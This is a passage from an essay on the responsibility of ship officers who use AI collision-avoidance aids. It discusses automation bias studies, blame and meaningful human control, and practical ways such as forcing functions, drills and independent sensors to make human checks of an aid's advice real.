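| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate but very cautious | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, but students with the hard task and the accurate aid twice kept a share more than 30 percentage points above the prediction. They should have left most of the decision to the aid. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by copying it. A company that pressed its officers to disagree with the system more often, to show that they were still deciding, could make its ships less safe in the same way.

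The cautious aid left most of the decision to the students because about half of the items it flagged were intact. It distinguished the two kinds of item as well as the other accurate aid did, but whoever set it had weighed mistakes differently. A ship's program set to warn about every possible danger could similarly leave the officer to do most of the work of identifying the real ones.

The students' feelings of responsibility followed a similar pattern. Those with the hard task rated their own contribution 2.5 out of 7 on average with the accurate aid and 4.3 with the weaker one. Across the six conditions, average ratings correlated with measured shares at 0.94. However, averages from six conditions are weak evidence about individuals, and the ratings depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on what they had contributed. The students also learned after every trial whether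 they had been right, but an officer at sea often does not find out.

### Blame in a cheese factory

Other people may hold a person far more responsible than the formula suggests. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied this formula to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty.

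More than 99.9% of the alerts are correct. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,000 shekels on average, while walking over to check costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even an operator who suspects that an alert is false should therefore obey it, because it is almost certainly correct, and his share of the decision under the formula is zero.

The researchers described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The dairy's own control-room operator thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's.

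In another incident, the operator left to check a suspicious alert that turned out to be correct. Most of the five thought he had acted properly, but three still held him responsible for the cost of the delay.

The calculation left out the supervisor's argument that he had filled the tank himself half an hour earlier and the operator could have called him. The researchers compared only two choices, obeying the alert and walking to the tank, although a call would have taken much less effort.

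But the 30 tanks produce about 144 of these alerts a day, and calling before every flush would hardly be worthwhile, since it would save an average of only about 1.3 shekels per alert. The operator needed a reason to call about this particular alert. He would have had one if his screen had shown when each tank was last filled, because a full tank normally lasts four hours. It was up to the factory whether to add that information.

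Five people are too few to show a general pattern, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal. But *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises a study with a similar result. Participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

### Thirty seconds to accept a turn

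Philosophers and other scholars disagree about what a person owes when she has the final decision but little influence over it. Suppose an officer is on watch at night in heavy rain. Her company has set the collision-avoidance program to warn late so that there are fewer alarms. The program warns that another ship is too close and proposes a turn to starboard. She has 30 seconds to accept the turn before it will no longer be enough. At 15 knots, her ship covers about 230 metres in that time.

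She reads the proposal, glances at the radar, looks out into the rain and accepts. The program has lost track of a small fishing boat, and the ship hits it.

*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes the usual philosophical view that a person is responsible for something only if she controlled the actions that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. The officer could have rejected the turn, so she had some control. She knew the program could be wrong, but had little chance of finding out that it was wrong this time.

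Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when machines can learn, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. Normally, an operator accepts responsibility by using a machine as its manual describes, because the manual lets her predict what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is responsible.

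Machines that learn upset this arrangement because their behaviour can change after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground is safe to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

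His argument is strongest if the officer's program kept learning at sea and came to ignore weak echoes in rain. If the maker trained it ashore and then stopped it from learning further, the maker could have tested it in rain before selling it. In either case, nobody needed to predict this particular error, because the company knew the program would sometimes be wrong and still chose a setting that left the officer 30 seconds to notice.

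Matthias makes a similar concession in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer of lifts that learn might be responsible for selling them without properly warning of the dangers. The gap therefore seems narrower than he suggests. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the program losing the boat, but people can still be to blame for relying on it without a workable check. The officer's problem is closer to da Luz's capability gap, in which a person is responsible but lacks the means to do the job.

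### Control without pressing the button

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent such gaps through design. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that no human would answer for a killing. The two philosophers set out two necessary conditions for such control, drawing on a theory of free will in which control depends on responding to reasons.

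The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second condition, tracing, requires that people can trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

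In the officer's case, the relevant reason was to avoid hitting people, and the relevant fact was the presence of the fishing boat, which the program's advice did not reflect. One missed echo does not prove that the system generally fails the tracking condition. But if the program regularly loses small boats in rain, it fails the condition in that weather, even if an officer approves each turn.

The late warning is harder to judge because the people whose reasons count may want different things. The company wanted fewer alarms and the officer needed more time, so a setting based on the company's reasons worked against hers. The students with the cautious aid had a milder version of this problem.

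The officer may not satisfy the tracing condition if nobody told her that the program loses track of small boats. An engineer who knew about the weakness, or a fleet manager who had read reports of it, might satisfy it. The condition could therefore hold because of someone ashore who had no way to stop the turn. It helps identify someone who should have acted earlier, but it does not determine how to divide the blame between that person and the officer.

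On this account, an officer's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A well-tested system that responds to the right facts could be under such control while acting by itself. A system that ignores small boats could fall short of it even if an officer approves everything the system does.

### When the officer protects the system

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The Observer applied the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots in an Air France accident and the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash.

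If the company dismisses the officer after the collision but keeps the late-warning setting, the next officer will have the same 30 seconds to decide. If nearly all competent officers would also have accepted the turn, replacing her will do little to prevent another collision.

The term "moral crumple zone" can mislead if investigators apply it just because the person nearest the accident took the blame. They first have to show that this person had limited control. Otherwise the term only labels an outcome, as Dekker and Hollnagel said of "complacency". The term does not fit the master of the Solong, for example, who could have avoided the collision, according to the judge's findings.

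Elish's concept concerns blame after a failure, but having a human overseer can also help a flawed system win approval beforehand. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that most evidence shows people cannot provide the protection these policies rely on. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their algorithms cause.

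Suppose a company will accept one uncaught error per 10,000 recommendations, and its program makes ten errors in that number. If the company assumes its officers will catch 95% of them, it expects only 0.5 to get through and can approve the program. But if officers with 30 seconds to decide catch only 40%, six will get through. The officers will have prevented four errors, but the company approved the program only because it expected them to prevent nine or ten.

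The example also shows a limit to Green's argument. The officer catches four errors, so the check makes a ship that already carries the program safer. Green's evidence comes largely from government and other decisions ashore, while an officer may have a window, a radar and a compass to check the program against. His criticism applies most strongly to companies and regulators that approve a system because of a human check they have never tested.

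### The case for holding the officer responsible

Officers take charge of a watch knowingly. They are trained and paid for it and know that equipment fails, so they can hardly object in general to being held responsible. Matthias's account partly supports this, since an operator accepts responsibility by using a machine, but only for a machine that behaves as described. If the manufacturer knew about the problem with small boats and left it out of the manual, the officer did not knowingly accept that risk. A junior officer also usually can't refuse to use the equipment on her ship.

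This argument applies better to the rest of her watch than to the last 30 seconds. By taking charge, she agreed to keep a proper look-out before the warning came, but not to take the blame for a boat that the rain had hidden the whole time.

There is also a safety argument for having one accountable person. If the officer, the company and the manufacturer each expect another to catch mistakes, perhaps nobody will. In an emergency, somebody needs clear authority to act, as the conflicting instructions at Überlingen showed. These are strong reasons to put one person in charge, but they don't mean that person should take all the blame afterwards.

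The threat of blame encourages people to take care only if taking care reduces their risk of being blamed. The operator at the dairy could be blamed for obeying an alert or for leaving to check it, so the threat gave him little reason to check an alert rather than obey it. An officer who expects to be blamed for any collision, however carefully she checked, is in a similar position.

Holding others responsible too does not have to reduce the officer's responsibility. Shares of compensation have to add up to 100%, because the injured fisherman can recover his losses only once, but shares of moral blame don't have to. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, neither is only half to blame because the other helped. Similarly, if the officer never looked up and the manufacturer hid a known fault, neither can use the other's conduct as an excuse.

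Douer and Meyer's fraction can be misleading here because a share of 0.08 for the officer seems to leave 0.92 for the program, which cannot be held responsible. The people who built, bought and configured the program can be held responsible for how it behaves, but this does not reduce the officer's own duty to 8%.

People do not always judge this way. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked 628 people across three studies to judge descriptions of humans and machines working together in driving, medicine and the military. In the third study, the more participants blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. An officer's lawyer therefore has a reason to emphasise the program's faults even if the officer was careless, and a manufacturer's lawyer has a reason to emphasise the officer's carelessness even if the program was defective. Investigators could reduce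 this effect by judging each party's actions separately before anyone divides the blame.

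## What makes a person's check on the system real?

A check is real if it could lead the officer to a different answer from the program's while there is still time to act on it. Pressing "accept" after a glance at the screen rarely meets that standard. Researchers have tested several ways to improve the check, but seldom on a ship's bridge, and most take more of the officer's time or attention.

### Judging the traffic before seeing the advice

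An officer who sees a proposed turn before assessing the traffic herself tends to check the turn and not the traffic. A program can instead withhold its advice until she has entered what she would do. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts the habit of accepting an answer.

In an online experiment, 199 people had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In some versions, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In others, people had to wait for it or give their own answer first.

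| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall scores were nearly equal with and without forcing, which implies that it lowered scores by about five percentage points on questions where the AI was right. That trade-off could be worthwhile on a ship, where one bad turn may do more harm than several slightly clumsy ones.

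The method does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative design in AI chats, cites earlier research in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing did particularly little for those of the 373 participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

Entering a plan would also soon become a reflex if the officer had to do it for every vessel on the screen, as acknowledging a warning horn may for train drivers. The program should therefore prompt her for a plan only when it is about to recommend a manoeuvre and there are many minutes left, and it should never delay an urgent warning.

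*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a less intrusive design, in which people saw the AI's advice only if it differed from a decision they had already made. This would spare an officer most interruptions, but it would not help if she and the program had both missed a fishing boat, because they would agree.

### Showing what the program is unsure of

A program can display a confidence figure beside its advice so that the officer checks doubtful cases more carefully. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with 56 psychology students who steered a simulated ship past another. An aid recommended turns, a quarter of which were wrong.

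Students who saw the confidence figure followed 76% of the correct recommendations and 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and 51% for those who did not see it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study therefore did not show that the figure helped, and it was too small to rule out that the figure made wrong advice more persuasive.

The confidence figures may have been part of the problem. On the easiest encounters, the aid was always right but displayed a confidence of 75 to 80%. On the hardest, it displayed 65 to 69% and was wrong 41% of the time. A student had little reason to treat 67% very differently from 77%, although the real difference in reliability was about 40 points. Figures closer to the aid's actual accuracy might have worked.

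A percentage also doesn't show the officer what to do. If the display read "Radar only, no AIS, last camera detection 40 seconds ago," she would know to pick up the binoculars. The program cannot attach a warning to a boat it has not detected, but it can warn her that heavy rain is hiding small targets within three miles. More information is not always better. In one experiment, people supervising an automated agent made faster and worse decisions after they received additional information that left the situation ambiguous.

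### Explaining the manoeuvre

The best evidence on explanations at sea comes from *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues. They asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of detail, covering the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

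More detail improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without increasing their mental workload. It also offset the loss of comprehension that complex traffic would otherwise have caused. However, the navigators took longer to understand the planned action when the display included the reasoning, and the researchers advise caution where time is short. The delay is a problem for an officer who has ten seconds to veto an action, though not for one who has 20 minutes.

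*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the literature review that preceded this experiment, found less consistent results for workload. Workload rose in some studies, in one case apparently because people had more text to read, and stayed the same or fell in others.

A contrastive explanation answers the narrower question of why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, the program gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for collision risk, breaking the COLREGs, and departing from the planned course and speed, then selects the one with the lowest total. The explanation compares the selected manoeuvre with the original route and one alternative, and names the penalty on which the selected manoeuvre has the greatest advantage.

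Suppose a turn has a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the planned route, while slowing down has penalties of 6 and 1. The system recommends the turn because its total penalty is 5, against 7 for slowing down. An officer reading the explanation would learn that the turn keeps the ships further apart, but not that slowing down would keep the ship closer to its planned route. The explanation is designed to give the best argument for the recommendation and none against it, but an officer who is supposed to judge the recommendation needs both.

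The researchers showed the explanations to four experienced deck officers, who watched videos of four encounters and could pause and rewind them. The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough. Another thought explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

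In an encounter with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four officers rejected the program's proposal. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs. Explaining the program's penalties could not have resolved this disagreement, because the program did not negotiate with other ships. The study had only four participants and did not measure whether their decisions were right, so it is useful mainly for designing a larger one.

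A person can understand a program's reasoning and still miss its mistakes. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations can make people accept more wrong advice, and in five studies with 731 participants they reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. The explanation "passes 1.2 miles clear" meets that condition if the officer can measure the distance on the radar, but "complies with Rule 15" does not, because she has to classify the encounter herself to check it.

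Pharmer and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they told 72 other students in advance that the aid took the collision rules into account. The students were nearly as likely to accept bad advice as good, following 68% of the aid's wrong turn recommendations and 72% of its correct ones. In an earlier study without this explanation, students had followed 85% of the wrong recommendations. The explanation may have helped, but the comparison is between separate studies, and the paper gives two figures, 48% and 63%, for how often the earlier students accepted left turns.

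### Practising with failures, and without the program

People check a system more thoroughly after seeing it fail than after only being told that it can. In the life-support experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants only heard that the diagnostic aid might be wrong, while others received wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had experienced the failures later checked more of the relevant readings, though still not all of them.

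On a bridge simulator, an instructor could shift a ship's AIS position, swap two tracks, or remove a small boat from the display. These simulated failures need to vary, because the training in Skitka's experiment reduced errors of commission but not of omission. An officer who has practised only with bad recommendations may be no better at noticing when one is missing.

Simulator time is expensive, and a session with many failures can teach officers to distrust a good program. If a third of the recommendations in an exercise are wrong but only one in 500 is wrong at sea, the instructor should explain the difference and spend some of the session on cases where rejecting the advice would be a mistake.

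Officers also need to keep handling traffic without advice. Porathe asks in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* how long it takes for an experienced officer to become inexperienced. He points out that a person usually has to take over when something is wrong, which takes more skill than routine work. He recalls that when steam was replacing sail, cadets still needed time on ocean-going sailing ships to qualify as masters. As those ships became scarce, one Finnish shipowner crewed his sailing ships with paying apprentices.

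A shipping company could have each officer handle some encounters in open water with the system's recommendations hidden and the collision alarm still on. Practice for crowded waters is better done in a simulator. Practicing at sea would be slightly less safe than using the recommendations, and nobody has established how much practice is enough.

### Answering for the check

A company can hold an officer accountable for the outcome or for how she reached her decision. Outcomes are a poor guide to whether she checked the system's advice, because most unchecked advice turns out to be right. If two officers accept the same recommendation without checking it and only one has a collision, a company that judges by outcomes lets the other keep accepting advice unchecked.

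A master could judge how a watch officer makes decisions by picking one encounter from an uneventful watch and asking her which vessel worried her, how she checked it and what would have changed her mind. This takes five minutes and gives the officer a reason to check even on nights when nothing happens. The evidence for this practice is indirect. Among the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied, only the feeling of being accountable was associated with more checking.

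A check can also turn into paperwork. If the company requires three compass bearings for every vessel, some officers will write down bearings they never took. Answers to a few questions about a real encounter are harder to fake, especially if the master can compare them with the radar recording.

### Fewer alarms, and what they can detect

Ranking alarms by urgency can make the loudest ones worth answering. In the earlier example of ten true alarms and 50 false ones, if the program reserves its loud alarm for the most urgent cases, and these include nine of the true alarms and six of the false ones, the loud alarm is right 60% of the time instead of 17%. But one dangerous encounter now appears only as a quiet notice among 44 false ones. These figures are illustrative, but any ranking of alarms involves a similar trade-off.

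Porathe suggests a display that opens when the alarm goes off and contains only what the operator needs for the next one to ten minutes: the situation, the system's plan, other possible actions in order of preference, and a countdown to when the system will act. He designed it for people ashore who look after several ships and has not tested it. It could spare an officer from searching through several screens. But if the system misidentifies the problem, it will select the wrong information, and if it fails to detect the problem, the display will not open.

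A bridge watch alarm guards against the officer on watch falling asleep or collapsing. If the officer shows no activity within a set interval, which the IMO's standard allows to be from 3 to 12 minutes, the alarm sounds and eventually summons someone else. A ship doing 15 knots covers three nautical miles in 12 minutes, so the longest setting gives limited protection in traffic. An officer who has not looked outside for an hour can also reset the alarm by pressing a button.

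Cameras can track an officer's eyes, and this check is harder to pass out of habit. Zhang and colleagues also propose adjusting the amount of explanation the system gives, based on an estimate of the operator's mental state. Such monitoring might catch an officer who is drowsy or looking at her phone. But she can look at the radar while thinking about something else, so a company that treats "eyes on the screen" as proof of a check will overestimate its protection. Constant filming also intrudes on people who live where they work.

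### A second person or an independent sensor

A lookout can help mariners react faster and avoid collisions. Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, recreated a 2008 collision in the Dover Strait on a bridge simulator. Thirteen mariners handled the traffic alone, and another 13 had a lookout. Those with a lookout reacted 22.5% faster and had 61.5% fewer collisions. Their brain activity also indicated lower workload and stress, although the two groups' own workload ratings did not differ significantly.

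The study had 13 people in each group, so the collision figure is based on few events. It also did not include an AI adviser. The researchers used the same lookout every time and had him report all the targets consistently, which a tired seaman on a night watch may not do.

Skitka's pairs made no fewer errors than students working alone, but both members of a pair watched the same instruments. The lookout had one job and used his own eyes. A second person seems more likely to help if they have a separate source of information and report what they see before learning what the program displays.

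The same reasoning applies to equipment. Suppose a program misses 1% of small boats and a second detector misses 20%. If they fail independently, 0.2% of the boats will be missed by both. But if half of the program's misses happen in heavy rain that also blinds the second detector, both will miss 0.6% of the boats, three times as many. A buyer should ask what could make both devices fail at once, as the two position calculations on the Royal Majesty did.

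### When the aid says "routine" and the officer disagrees

In a November 2026 opinion piece, *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky proposes an exercise in which an AI aid gives a reassuring summary and an instructor supplies a conflicting observation. The trainee has to state the claim in the summary, which observations would confirm or contradict it, what is still unknown, and when to refer the matter to someone with more authority. He leaves the manoeuvre to qualified mariners. The example below adds times and distances, which a company would have to set with its own masters.

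A cargo ship is heading north at 15 knots on a clear night, with a junior officer and a lookout on the bridge. The aid labels a vessel five miles away as routine and predicts that it will pass 1.2 miles clear. The lookout reports a red light 30 degrees to starboard. Red marks a vessel's port side, so this one is crossing from right to left, and the officer will have to give way if there is a risk of collision. She thinks the light is hardly moving along the horizon. If she is right, the ships will meet in 20 minutes.

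| Time left | What the bridge team does |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | The officer tells the lookout that the aid predicts a safe pass but that she doubts it. She takes a compass bearing of 030 degrees and asks him to report any change in the light |
| 19 minutes | She opens the aid's details and finds that it is using only AIS for this vessel. She measures the radar echo directly, and it lies more than a mile from the AIS position |
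| 18 minutes | She calls the master, tells him what the aid predicts and what she has measured, and says that she will turn to starboard if the next bearing is the same |
| 16 minutes | The bearing is still 030 degrees. She checks the depth and traffic to starboard and turns 30 degrees, whether or not the master has arrived |
| 12 minutes | If cloud or glare has kept her from getting a second bearing, she stops waiting and acts as though the ships will collide |
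| Until the vessel is clear | She keeps measuring its bearing and distance, and the lookout keeps watching it |

The second bearing is a good test because it would change by about three degrees in those four minutes if the vessel were going to pass 1.2 miles away, but not at all if it were on a collision course. Neither the compass nor the radar echo depends on the other ship's reported position, so the fault that caused the aid's error cannot affect them. If the other vessel keeps its course and speed, the turn at 16 minutes will increase the distance to about 1.6 miles.

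The officer calls the master before she is certain, because he needs time to wake up and reach the bridge. When he arrives, she repeats the disagreement in one sentence, and he says clearly whether he is taking over. The decision remains hers until he takes over.

Afterwards, she logs the aid's label and predicted distance, the sensor it used, both bearings, the radar measurement, the time of the call, the turn and the actual passing distance. She also saves the aid's data, since an aid not covered by the MASS Code might not store it. Someone ashore then works out why the aid was wrong and tells the maker.

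If the second bearing had shown the aid was right, she would have made the same entry and the master would have gone back to bed. How he reacts to being woken for nothing matters, because an officer he has scolded once will wait longer before calling him next time.

### What a company can measure

A company needs to know how often its officers reject the program's advice and how many of those rejections were justified. Suppose the program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The officers reject 30, including 12 of the wrong ones.

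- They caught 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 60%.
- They were right in 12 of their 30 rejections, or 40%.
- They rejected 18 of the 980 correct recommendations, or just under 2%.

The company will learn about the eight errors that got through only if it also reviews advice that officers accepted. It can do this by replaying a random sample of encounters with the full radar and AIS records, which takes an experienced navigator's time.

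Real errors may be too rare to show how reliably people catch them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, using healthcare as an example. A shipping company could plant mistakes in simulator exercises or in replays of real voyages. It should not plant them during a live encounter, because an officer who missed one could have a collision.

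A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If officers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Officers who know a drill is coming will also check more than they do at sea, so the result is probably an upper limit. Apart from measuring performance, regular drills may help because they give people occasional errors to find, which a reliable program almost never does.

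The third quantity is the time left to act, from when the officer finishes her check to the last moment when an ordinary manoeuvre would still work. In the example, she finished 16 minutes before the collision. A 60-degree turn could still have given a mile of clearance if the ship had been on its new heading by about six minutes before the collision. If we allow two minutes for the turn, she had about eight minutes to spare.

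The company should look at the shortest times officers have to spare, not only the average. If officers have eight minutes to spare in 95 encounters and none in the other five, the average is still 7.6 minutes. In those five encounters, they can press "accept" or "cancel" but have no time to find out which is right.
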